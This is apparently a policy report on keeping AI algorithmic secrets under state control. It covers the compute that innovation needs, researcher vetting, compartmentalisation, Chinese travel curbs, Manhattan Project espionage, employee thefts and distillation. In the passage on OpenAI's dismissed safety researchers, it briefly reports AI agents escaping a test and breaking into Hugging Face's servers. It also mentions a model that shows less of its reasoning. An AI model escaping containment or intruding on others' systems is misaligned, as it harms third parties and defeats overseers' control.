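If better algorithms drive progress, controlling chips can replace controlling people only if finding those algorithms also takes a lot of chips. Researchers have examined this in several studies, whose results seem at first to conflict.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that algorithmic innovation takes few chips. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. On the assumptions above, one H100 could repeat that work in little more than a day.

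He then found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or more hardware than eight H100s. A government could hardly prevent that half, because it would have to keep track of every group of eight chips. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some needed many chips at once for testing.

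However, the compute used to develop these innovations grew by about 2.5 times a year, and if that continues, the median one in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. Papers seldom report failed experiments or the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The list also omits reinforcement learning and anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. The research certainly used more compute than these totals, though a researcher short of chips could probably have managed with less.

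*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The researchers, most of them at MIT, removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that improvements they had not tested would contribute less than another factor of ten.

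To look for the missing gains, they trained a range of sizes of both transformers and LSTMs, the type of language model that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to transformers and DeepMind's better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its data, neither of which helps much on a small machine.

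These results should be treated with some caution, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and frontier models have many thousands of times more. They also leave a good part of the 22,000 unexplained. But other evidence supports them. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on faster chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most useful of DeepSeek's innovations work best at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some advances help even small models, while others, often including the largest leaps, show their benefits only as compute increases.

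Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach's team, because he measured the compute needed to find a method and they measured the benefit of using it. The transformer took little compute to invent but is most valuable to people with enormous clusters. A researcher with eight chips can therefore still make an important discovery, but may not be able to tell how important it is. Small experiments can also mislead. Kaplan was the lead author of a well-known 2020 rule for allocating a training budget, and later work found that the rule gave too little weight to data, partly because his models were small. DeepMind's correction, the second of the two big gains, took hundreds of training runs.

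### Chips and researchers as substitutes

Economists put the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it by hiring more researchers. If it is 0, more researchers achieve nothing without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Their basic equation is:

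ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly companies increase their research compute per staff member when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers can replace chips fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the frontier, so they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of measuring its raw compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that researchers could not replace experiments at all. Under this result, a state that held the chips could almost ignore clever people elsewhere, whereas under the first result it would still have to worry about them.

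The data don't show which estimate is right. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went into research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

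More recent work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that AI companies often devote much of their compute to experiments, and lists a shortage of compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because AI was doing some of the research, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was also studying a company with plenty of chips, so its finding is only weak evidence of what researchers could do without them.

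Some people already want to slow research by rationing its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what every chip is doing. In its example, the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. The plan needs a definition of such work, and *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers one that treats anything needing little compute as negligible. Barnett's list of innovations is the best reason to doubt that these activities are negligible. In a company with frontier models to test ideas on, a good researcher's experiment could be very valuable even if it used little compute.

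### Who would still need watching

On balance, a state that controlled the large clusters would control most frontier research for now. People elsewhere could still have good ideas, but the state could stop most of them from testing those ideas at full scale or getting the full benefit. It would also be the first to use anything they published. This would put it in a substantially better position than a state in 1939, when Joliot needed only a modest laboratory to make the discovery that Szilard wanted to keep secret.

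Chips matter even more when AI models do the research, because a company can run only as many copies of a model as its compute allows. Whoever controls the chips therefore controls the size of this workforce. But a few copies may be enough to make progress, so someone with stolen weights and a small cluster could run a research staff that no government had vetted.

Even Barnett, whose plan depends on strict control of chips, does not think that controlling chips would be enough. He expects that governments would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. One way would be to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks this may be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a rival would find it hard to recruit them in secret. But the system would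 fail if these researchers moved to a country that refused to take part, and the rules would have to cover people whose experiments fit on eight chips.

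## Vetting, separating and confining scientists

The regular interviews Barnett suggests would be mild by Second World War standards. At Los Alamos the US Army checked scientists' backgrounds, read their letters and restricted when they could leave. Some Chinese AI researchers now need permission to go abroad. Such controls can protect secrets, but they also turn away useful people, and they work only if enough scientists will put up with them.

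### Background checks

Governments vet people to find those who might give secrets away, either out of sympathy with another country or under pressure. In the United States, people who pass get a security clearance, which lets them see the secret material their job requires. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes much stricter vetting for a government project to build superintelligence. The Harrises are brothers who run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. Under their scheme, investigators would ask candidates where their relatives live and where they have travelled, then check the answers thoroughly.

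Vetters would ask about relatives because the Chinese government can put pressure on a researcher abroad through family at home. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the pressure usually begins with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career, and can go as far as imprisonment. Some targets are US citizens. Strict vetting would therefore turn away many people because of where their parents live, and AI companies depend heavily on such people. Harris and Harris want to expand Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that helps American national laboratories hire foreigners.

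The ordinary American clearance process is slow and misses a lot. The brothers' interviewees complained that investigators for Top Secret clearances make little use of public information and do not check foreign sources in the original language. One expert said that investigators may miss a criminal record from one county if the person has moved across the country. Better data would still not reveal a plan someone has told nobody about, and both scientists who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos had clearances.

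Vetting works least well on the people a programme needs most. In 1943 Army security officers did not want to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, because he had communist friends and relatives. General Groves ordered them to clear him anyway, since he considered Oppenheimer essential. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, when it could manage without him. A government that relied on a few dozen AI researchers would often have to choose, as Groves did, between following its security officers' advice and keeping someone it needed.

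### Compartmentalisation at Los Alamos

Compartmentalisation limits how much any one person can give away. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the US government applied it to uranium research in June 1940, when its Committee on Uranium came under a new defence research body that copied the Army's and Navy's security rules.

Groves wanted as much control as he could get over Los Alamos too. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he first planned a military laboratory with the scientists as uniformed officers. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit did, and Groves backed down while reserving the right to impose military status later. Oppenheimer cared more about free discussion inside the laboratory, and in return for it he accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world.

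By June 1943 Oppenheimer had settled the rules on access to information. People could see a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep the secret more easily. Group leaders could give access to particular pieces of information, and division leaders could give general access to anyone with a clearance. There were no rules about conversation, though the laboratory urged everyone to think before speaking. It also started a colloquium, soon weekly, on technical problems across the whole laboratory.

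Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the wider project, and Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and the Chicago laboratory that developed the reactors, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

Groves had a reasonable case for compartmentalization. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) argues that he knew the scientists' work was crucial but saw it as only one of many critical parts of the project. Most of the project's employees could run a machine or pour concrete without knowing what their work was for. But a physicist investigating why a design failed might need a fact from any other group, and could not always know in advance which one. An AI company could similarly keep its electricians and sales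 staff away from training methods with little effect on their work. Separating the researchers who decide what to try next would be harder.

AI companies already compartmentalize what they share with outsiders. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' republication of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's and told its own people to share information with them. Anthropic made an exception for some subjects, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), because it thought they were especially likely to leak. The exception protects a valuable secret, but an evaluator who does not know a model's design may find it harder to judge whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

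### Sealed rooms and monitoring

A fence nearly three metres high, topped with barbed wire, surrounded the technical area at Los Alamos, and badges of different colours showed who could go where. The Army censored private letters from December 1943, and security staff listened to some long-distance calls. The scientists were careless with documents, and night patrols confiscated about thirty unlocked ones a week. This worried Oppenheimer because it gave the Army a reason to take over the laboratory's security.

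AI companies would have more to fear from eavesdropping. Harris and Harris argue that in a five-minute conversation experts could pass on a secret worth billions of dollars, and that laser microphones can pick up speech from an office in a crowded city. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the authorities arrested a Saudi national in 2026 on suspicion of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A sealed room protects against this kind of spying. For better protection, the brothers recommend building new laboratories far from any city.

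They concede that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco for a remote site under close surveillance, but suspect that many of the best would go, because they see their work as a calling and would hate to be left behind. Wartime physicists moved to a desert mesa, but they had a war to justify it, and researchers today can get very good pay without moving.

Monitoring covers what people do with the information they have. A company can record which files its staff open and copy, and Harris and Harris would also require staff to hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection. Simpler checks can miss theft that looks like ordinary work. *Situational Awareness* cites the indictment of a Google engineer who pasted confidential code into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account without anyone noticing at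 the time. Monitoring also can't erase what employees remember after they leave.

### Leaving, travelling and the threat of prison

For that reason Aschenbrenner wants researchers to have less freedom to leave. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, enforces almost no contract that stops an employee from joining a competitor. A federal law could override this and require, say, a year's paid leave before a new job. A year might be long enough, since rivals can rediscover some algorithmic secrets within months. But the requirement would put off ambitious people who did not want to lose a year in a fast-moving field, and the government could not enforce it against someone who had already moved abroad.

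A state can limit travel to keep scientists in the country, or at least in one place. At first, Los Alamos residents could leave the area only in emergencies. From autumn 1944 they could make nearby trips, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, where they might meet more people. Scientists needed permission from both Oppenheimer and the security office to visit another laboratory.

The United States confined Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, for much longer. He lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and the government stopped him from leaving the country for five years, by which time it expected his knowledge to be out of date. It then let him go to China, where his skill was still useful even if his specific secrets had aged, and he went on to lead the country's missile programme.

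Criminal penalties help enforce the other rules. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. The law protects a company's information only if the company has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and it does not apply to people who work out the same method themselves. A law like the one for Restricted Data could cover them too. But the government still has to catch the person and prove the case in court, which may mean revealing evidence it would rather keep secret. It never charged Theodore Hall, one of the Los Alamos spies.

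### Whether a few dozen people can keep a secret

Aschenbrenner's best argument that these measures are feasible is that a company need not apply them to everyone. In 2024 he thought thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets. He estimated that only dozens at each company needed to know how to carry out a given breakthrough, even if more had to know the general idea. A company could vet those people, separate them from the rest and watch them closely.

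He compares AI companies with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which use mathematical models to trade. People at these firms told him they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet the firms keep their secrets and stay ahead without military protection or the threat of prison for employees who talk.

The example is less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests. Two months before he published his essays, Jane Street had sued a rival firm, Millennium, accusing two former Jane Street traders of taking a valuable strategy there. The traders denied it, and the firms later settled. Trading firms also mostly guard against competitors, whereas Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to face a large intelligence service willing to go to almost any length.

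The figure of a few dozen also covers only one breakthrough. Suppose a frontier model combines forty unpublished methods, and fifty people know the details of each. If no one knows more than one method, 2,000 people hold important secrets. If the same fifty people know them all, the company has fewer people to watch, but any one of them could reveal all forty methods. The general idea behind a method may be valuable even without the details, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests.

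In 2025 the companies were far from the arrangement he describes, if the people Harris and Harris interviewed are right. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws in the company's systems. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said security staff and managers left the flaws unfixed for months after people reported them, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since. Researchers hired and recommended people from their own social circles with hardly any thought for national security. The brothers, who had no connection with the companies, were hearing about confidential training runs from friends as early as 2020.

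Several researchers said that security had since improved, though not enough to stop a foreign state. The brothers conclude that China has probably penetrated every leading American company and that people should assume it knows all the companies' algorithmic secrets. This judgement comes from anonymous security professionals, and the published version, which the brothers partly redacted, does not prove it. The brothers also want the government to spend heavily on the security they describe. Their more specific stories are harder to dismiss, but they are about companies that had barely tried to keep secrets. A company that did try could probably protect a new method for some months, which might be long enough.

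### China's travel controls

China is now trying travel limits on staff at private AI companies. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, in March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI executives and researchers not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going, out of concern about data leaks, technology theft and poaching. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans, though they did not necessarily need approval.

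By May 2026, Chinese officials had told selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before any foreign trip, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state firms, but it had seldom restricted employees of private companies. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, so a junior researcher could be on the list while the researcher's manager was not. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek had asked some staff to hand in their passports.

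In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report. A researcher whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to come home. It is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the original list, or how many people are on it. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither the ministry responsible nor the companies answered Bloomberg's questions.

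A separate set of rules, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's official summary, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), is mostly about safety warnings for tourists. The provision relevant to AI lets the commerce ministry and other authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that these bans have no stated time limit and may come without warning.

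The order is narrower than the list of people who need approval. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), written by lawyers, says the authorities can use it only after a violation and cannot stop someone just because of their job or employer. But if officials define security broadly, a violation could be easy to find. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, says people could easily face bans without even the basic protections in the text. China's immigration authority insists in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that ordinary travel is unaffected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *‘No problem at all’* (2026) think the order mostly puts existing practice into writing but gives officials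 more power over sensitive trips. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about export rules, had found no reported use of the technology ban by 6 November.

The authorities did not need the new order to stop the founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving China. Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao had founded the company in China and moved it to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called the two men to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. They faced no charges, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

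Beijing blocked the sale in April. In August, after Manus had cancelled the sale, the government was planning to let the founders travel again, according to a Financial Times story covered by RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) ("Beijing to lift travel ban on AI company's founders"). By October it had lifted the ban, and Manus had raised more than $500 million in new funding, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) ("Manus raises $500 million after takeover dispute, exit ban on founder Xiao Hong lifted"). The ban helped the government undo a deal between two companies based outside China. The government could impose it only because the founders had come to Beijing, and other founders abroad may now refuse such an invitation.

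Nobody has yet published figures on whether the controls are driving researchers away. Bloomberg expects the controls to make recruitment harder and to push engineers with international ambitions to leave earlier in their careers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done very well at bringing people back but that these returns might now be "one way journeys". These predictions are plausible, since a young engineer who is not yet on the list has a reason to leave while it is still easy.

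The data would be hard to interpret even if they existed. The Carnegie Endowment's figures on Chinese-educated researchers come from papers that predate the approval requirement. If the share working in China rises in the next few years, the country may have become more attractive, or people may be unable to leave. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to count young engineers leaving China separately from people returning from abroad. The American government would benefit if fewer researchers returned to China, provided that it let those who did not return stay and work.

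### Consent

Even the Manhattan Project depended on scientists who could object. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of their main disputes with the military was over their right to petition the president about using the bomb. In June 1945 Szilard sent Edward Teller at Los Alamos a petition by scientists in Chicago and asked him to circulate it. In the petition, as Teller recalled in a memoir on the Federation of American Scientists website, the scientists said they had begun the work because the United States might itself have been attacked with such a bomb. By the time of the petition, Germany had surrendered. Still, very few people left the project for reasons of conscience. The best-known is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who returned to Britain in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb.

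AI researchers can leave much more easily, and have threatened to do so. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts. Many said they would go to Microsoft if he wasn't reinstated, and the board gave in within days. A government that took over a frontier company could face the same threat, unless it made resignation illegal or offered the staff something they wanted more than leaving.

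Some staff would welcome more government involvement. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of everyone at the frontier companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 staff. But staff who want the government involved because they hope it will slow the research may be the least willing to join a secret programme to accelerate it.

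Wang was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni had been urging companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot follow. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

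OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and show the messages they had sent to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom investigators suspected of the leak. Some had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said they had also found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own public letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or outspokenness, and promised to keep working with outside safety assessors. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that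 this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Korbak says managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says managers told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to it, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

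*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the letter in which the three said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three mishandled. Similarly, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

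A company can dismiss employees for talking to the wrong person, but they can then defend themselves in public and find another job. In a state programme, they might face a trial in which much of the evidence was secret. Staff would have more reason to keep quiet about leaks and mistakes. Harris and Harris learned of the flaws in OpenAI's systems from a former employee, who might not have spoken to outsiders if doing so risked prison.

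## How secrets leak from a controlled programme

Vetting, sealed rooms and prison sentences control a programme's own staff, so they help against leaks by insiders who spy, join a rival or talk carelessly. They help less when a foreign state breaks into the programme's computers, and hardly at all when a customer copies a model's outputs.

### What can leak

Short ideas are the easiest secrets to pass on. An engineer can tell a rival in one sentence that rewarding a model for right answers works better than rewarding each step of its reasoning, and leave nothing for a security team to find. Code carries far more detail, but a company writes it for its own chips and tools, so a thief has to adapt it. Weights are harder to steal unnoticed because the file is large, but once they leak, nobody can get them back. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model,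 and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

Tacit knowledge seldom leaks unless someone who has it moves to another project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that spies might bring experienced staff over from the leading project, but notes that distrust limited the usefulness of the agents who moved to the Soviet Union. Distrust is less of a problem for a rival company that offers people jobs.

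| Route | What it mostly carries | What a state can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy on the staff | Documents, code, ideas | Vet people, limit access, threaten prison | Spies who pass the vetting |
| Departing employee | Ideas, tacit knowledge | Delay new jobs, restrict travel | Memory, and staff already abroad |
| Intrusion | Weights, code, documents | Disconnect networks, lend experts | Attacks through suppliers or insiders |
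| Careless talk | Ideas | Classify information, isolate the site | Official announcements |
| Copying outputs | A model's abilities | Restrict who may use the model | Any model on general sale |

Government help seems most valuable against intrusion, since few companies can match a foreign intelligence service. But governments have also been breached. *Situational Awareness* lists past intrusions, including one into an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. In another, foreign intruders stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government, the records it kept from vetting people.

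### Fuchs and Hall

Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, these spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, and the two most important were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall.

Fuchs had been a communist activist in Germany and fled to England after the Nazis took power. In his written confession, he said that he had joined the Communist Party because the Social Democrats had failed to oppose Hitler effectively, and that he had come to put party discipline above his own conscience. He was already working on the bomb in England when he told a German communist leader that he had information Soviet intelligence might want. He kept spying after he moved to the American project. He later took money from his Soviet handlers, but said he did so only to prove his loyalty.

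Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to help. According to notes from the KGB's archives, he thought the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with the bomb. He reasoned that since nobody could take it away from other countries, Moscow should follow their progress so that no one could blackmail it at a peace conference. More than fifty years later, he suggested that a lasting American monopoly might have led to the use of atomic bombs on China.

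American security did not catch Fuchs or Hall during the war. The FBI and Army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of finding spies, and Groves worried more about Congress discovering the project's budget than about spies. After the war, he told a congressional hearing that his security staff had concentrated on indiscretions, not disloyalty. Codebreakers reading old Soviet cables identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed the next year. The same cables exposed Hall, but the government did not prosecute him because doing so would have revealed that it had read them.

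The spies passed on methods of separating uranium, plans for an Oak Ridge plant and a tiny sample of uranium-235. The most valuable item was the design for the plutonium implosion bomb, which Moscow received from two sources. The scientists in charge needed the second copy to make sure that the first was not an American trick. They had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed. In August 1949 the Soviet Union successfully tested a copy of the American bomb.

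The stolen design also weakened the Western monopoly on high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from its low-grade ore, but separating enough uranium-235 from that ore for the simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Chip controls have a similar weakness, since an algorithmic secret that reduces the compute needed for training is most useful to a rival that cannot buy enough chips.

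Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language study of the Soviet programme, thought it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which would mean they saved two or three years. Michael Gordin thinks the spying may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they received, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Holloway's figure seems to be an informed guess, but it is easier to believe than zero, since checking a design usually takes less work than inventing one. Checking a stolen training method might be quicker still, because a company can try it on a small model first.

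Even a short delay could have mattered. Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he believed his new bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

### The Smyth Report

The American government itself published some of the most useful information in the Smyth Report. Groves thought the report was safe to publish because it left out the most advanced technical secrets. His critics objected that even a general outline would save a rival time.

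Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. The report showed Soviet planners how large the American effort had been and which approaches might work. They used it as a guide to uranium separation methods, a checklist of problems and a textbook for the thousands of engineers they had drafted into the programme. Spies then filled in some of what it omitted. The published outline suited Stalin's decision to follow the American route as closely as possible, which he thought was the fastest and most reliable option.

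Like the nuclear programme, a state AI programme would have to choose what to disclose whenever it reported to the legislature, shared work with allies or announced a success. Clearances cannot prevent this kind of leak, because the people responsible for secrecy approve the disclosure.

### Thefts and alleged thefts by employees

The best-documented theft from an AI company is the one mentioned earlier, by the Google software engineer Linwei Ding. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. They would have helped a rival train models, but they contained no finished model.

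Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, and it logged file transfers. Its systems raised an alarm if someone's badge and computer appeared to be in different places, and staff who travelled to China had limited access to the network. According to the indictment, Ding had a colleague scan his badge in California while he was in China. When Google noticed an upload in December 2023, he told an investigator that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

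Three weeks later Google learned that Ding had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a Chinese start-up. It searched his records only after that, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 19 months before. He had already resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and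 feeble". But at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A state programme could threaten much longer sentences, but under a law like the one for Restricted Data, prosecutors would still have to show what a person intended or had reason to believe.

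The alleged bugging at OpenAI is a more recent case. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that on 30 September 2026 staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company installed a camera, which filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the set. The FBI arrested him in October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He is charged with unlawful eavesdropping, not theft. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

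In a November court filing, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on Alfozan's computer, many of which might contain trade secrets, along with some AI-generated transcripts. They also said he had been in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and that his lawyer says he has no special ties to its government. The court released him on bond late that month (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). If the prosecutors are right, dividing staff into compartments would have limited what he could read but would not have stopped him from recording conversations with a hidden device.

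Departing employees are difficult to control even when an employer goes to court. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok. It then sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the OpenAI case for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything or knew that he might have (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The dismissal did not settle what Li had done.

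Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Lin also considered it routine to ask an applicant about past projects, and worried that employers might otherwise face a lawsuit whenever they asked. A good interviewer can learn a lot from the answers. A government could ban such interviews for people who had worked on classified methods, but it could not enforce the ban on a company in another country.

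Court cases are a poor guide to how many secrets AI companies lose, because investigators mostly catch people who make mistakes. Ding stored Google's secrets in an account on Google's own cloud service. A trained spy would probably have been more careful, and a successful one would not appear in court records.

### Copying a model's outputs

A rival can also learn from a model without help from the staff of the company that made it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of requests, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service. The written reasoning behind an answer is especially useful for training, so the leading companies try to hide it.

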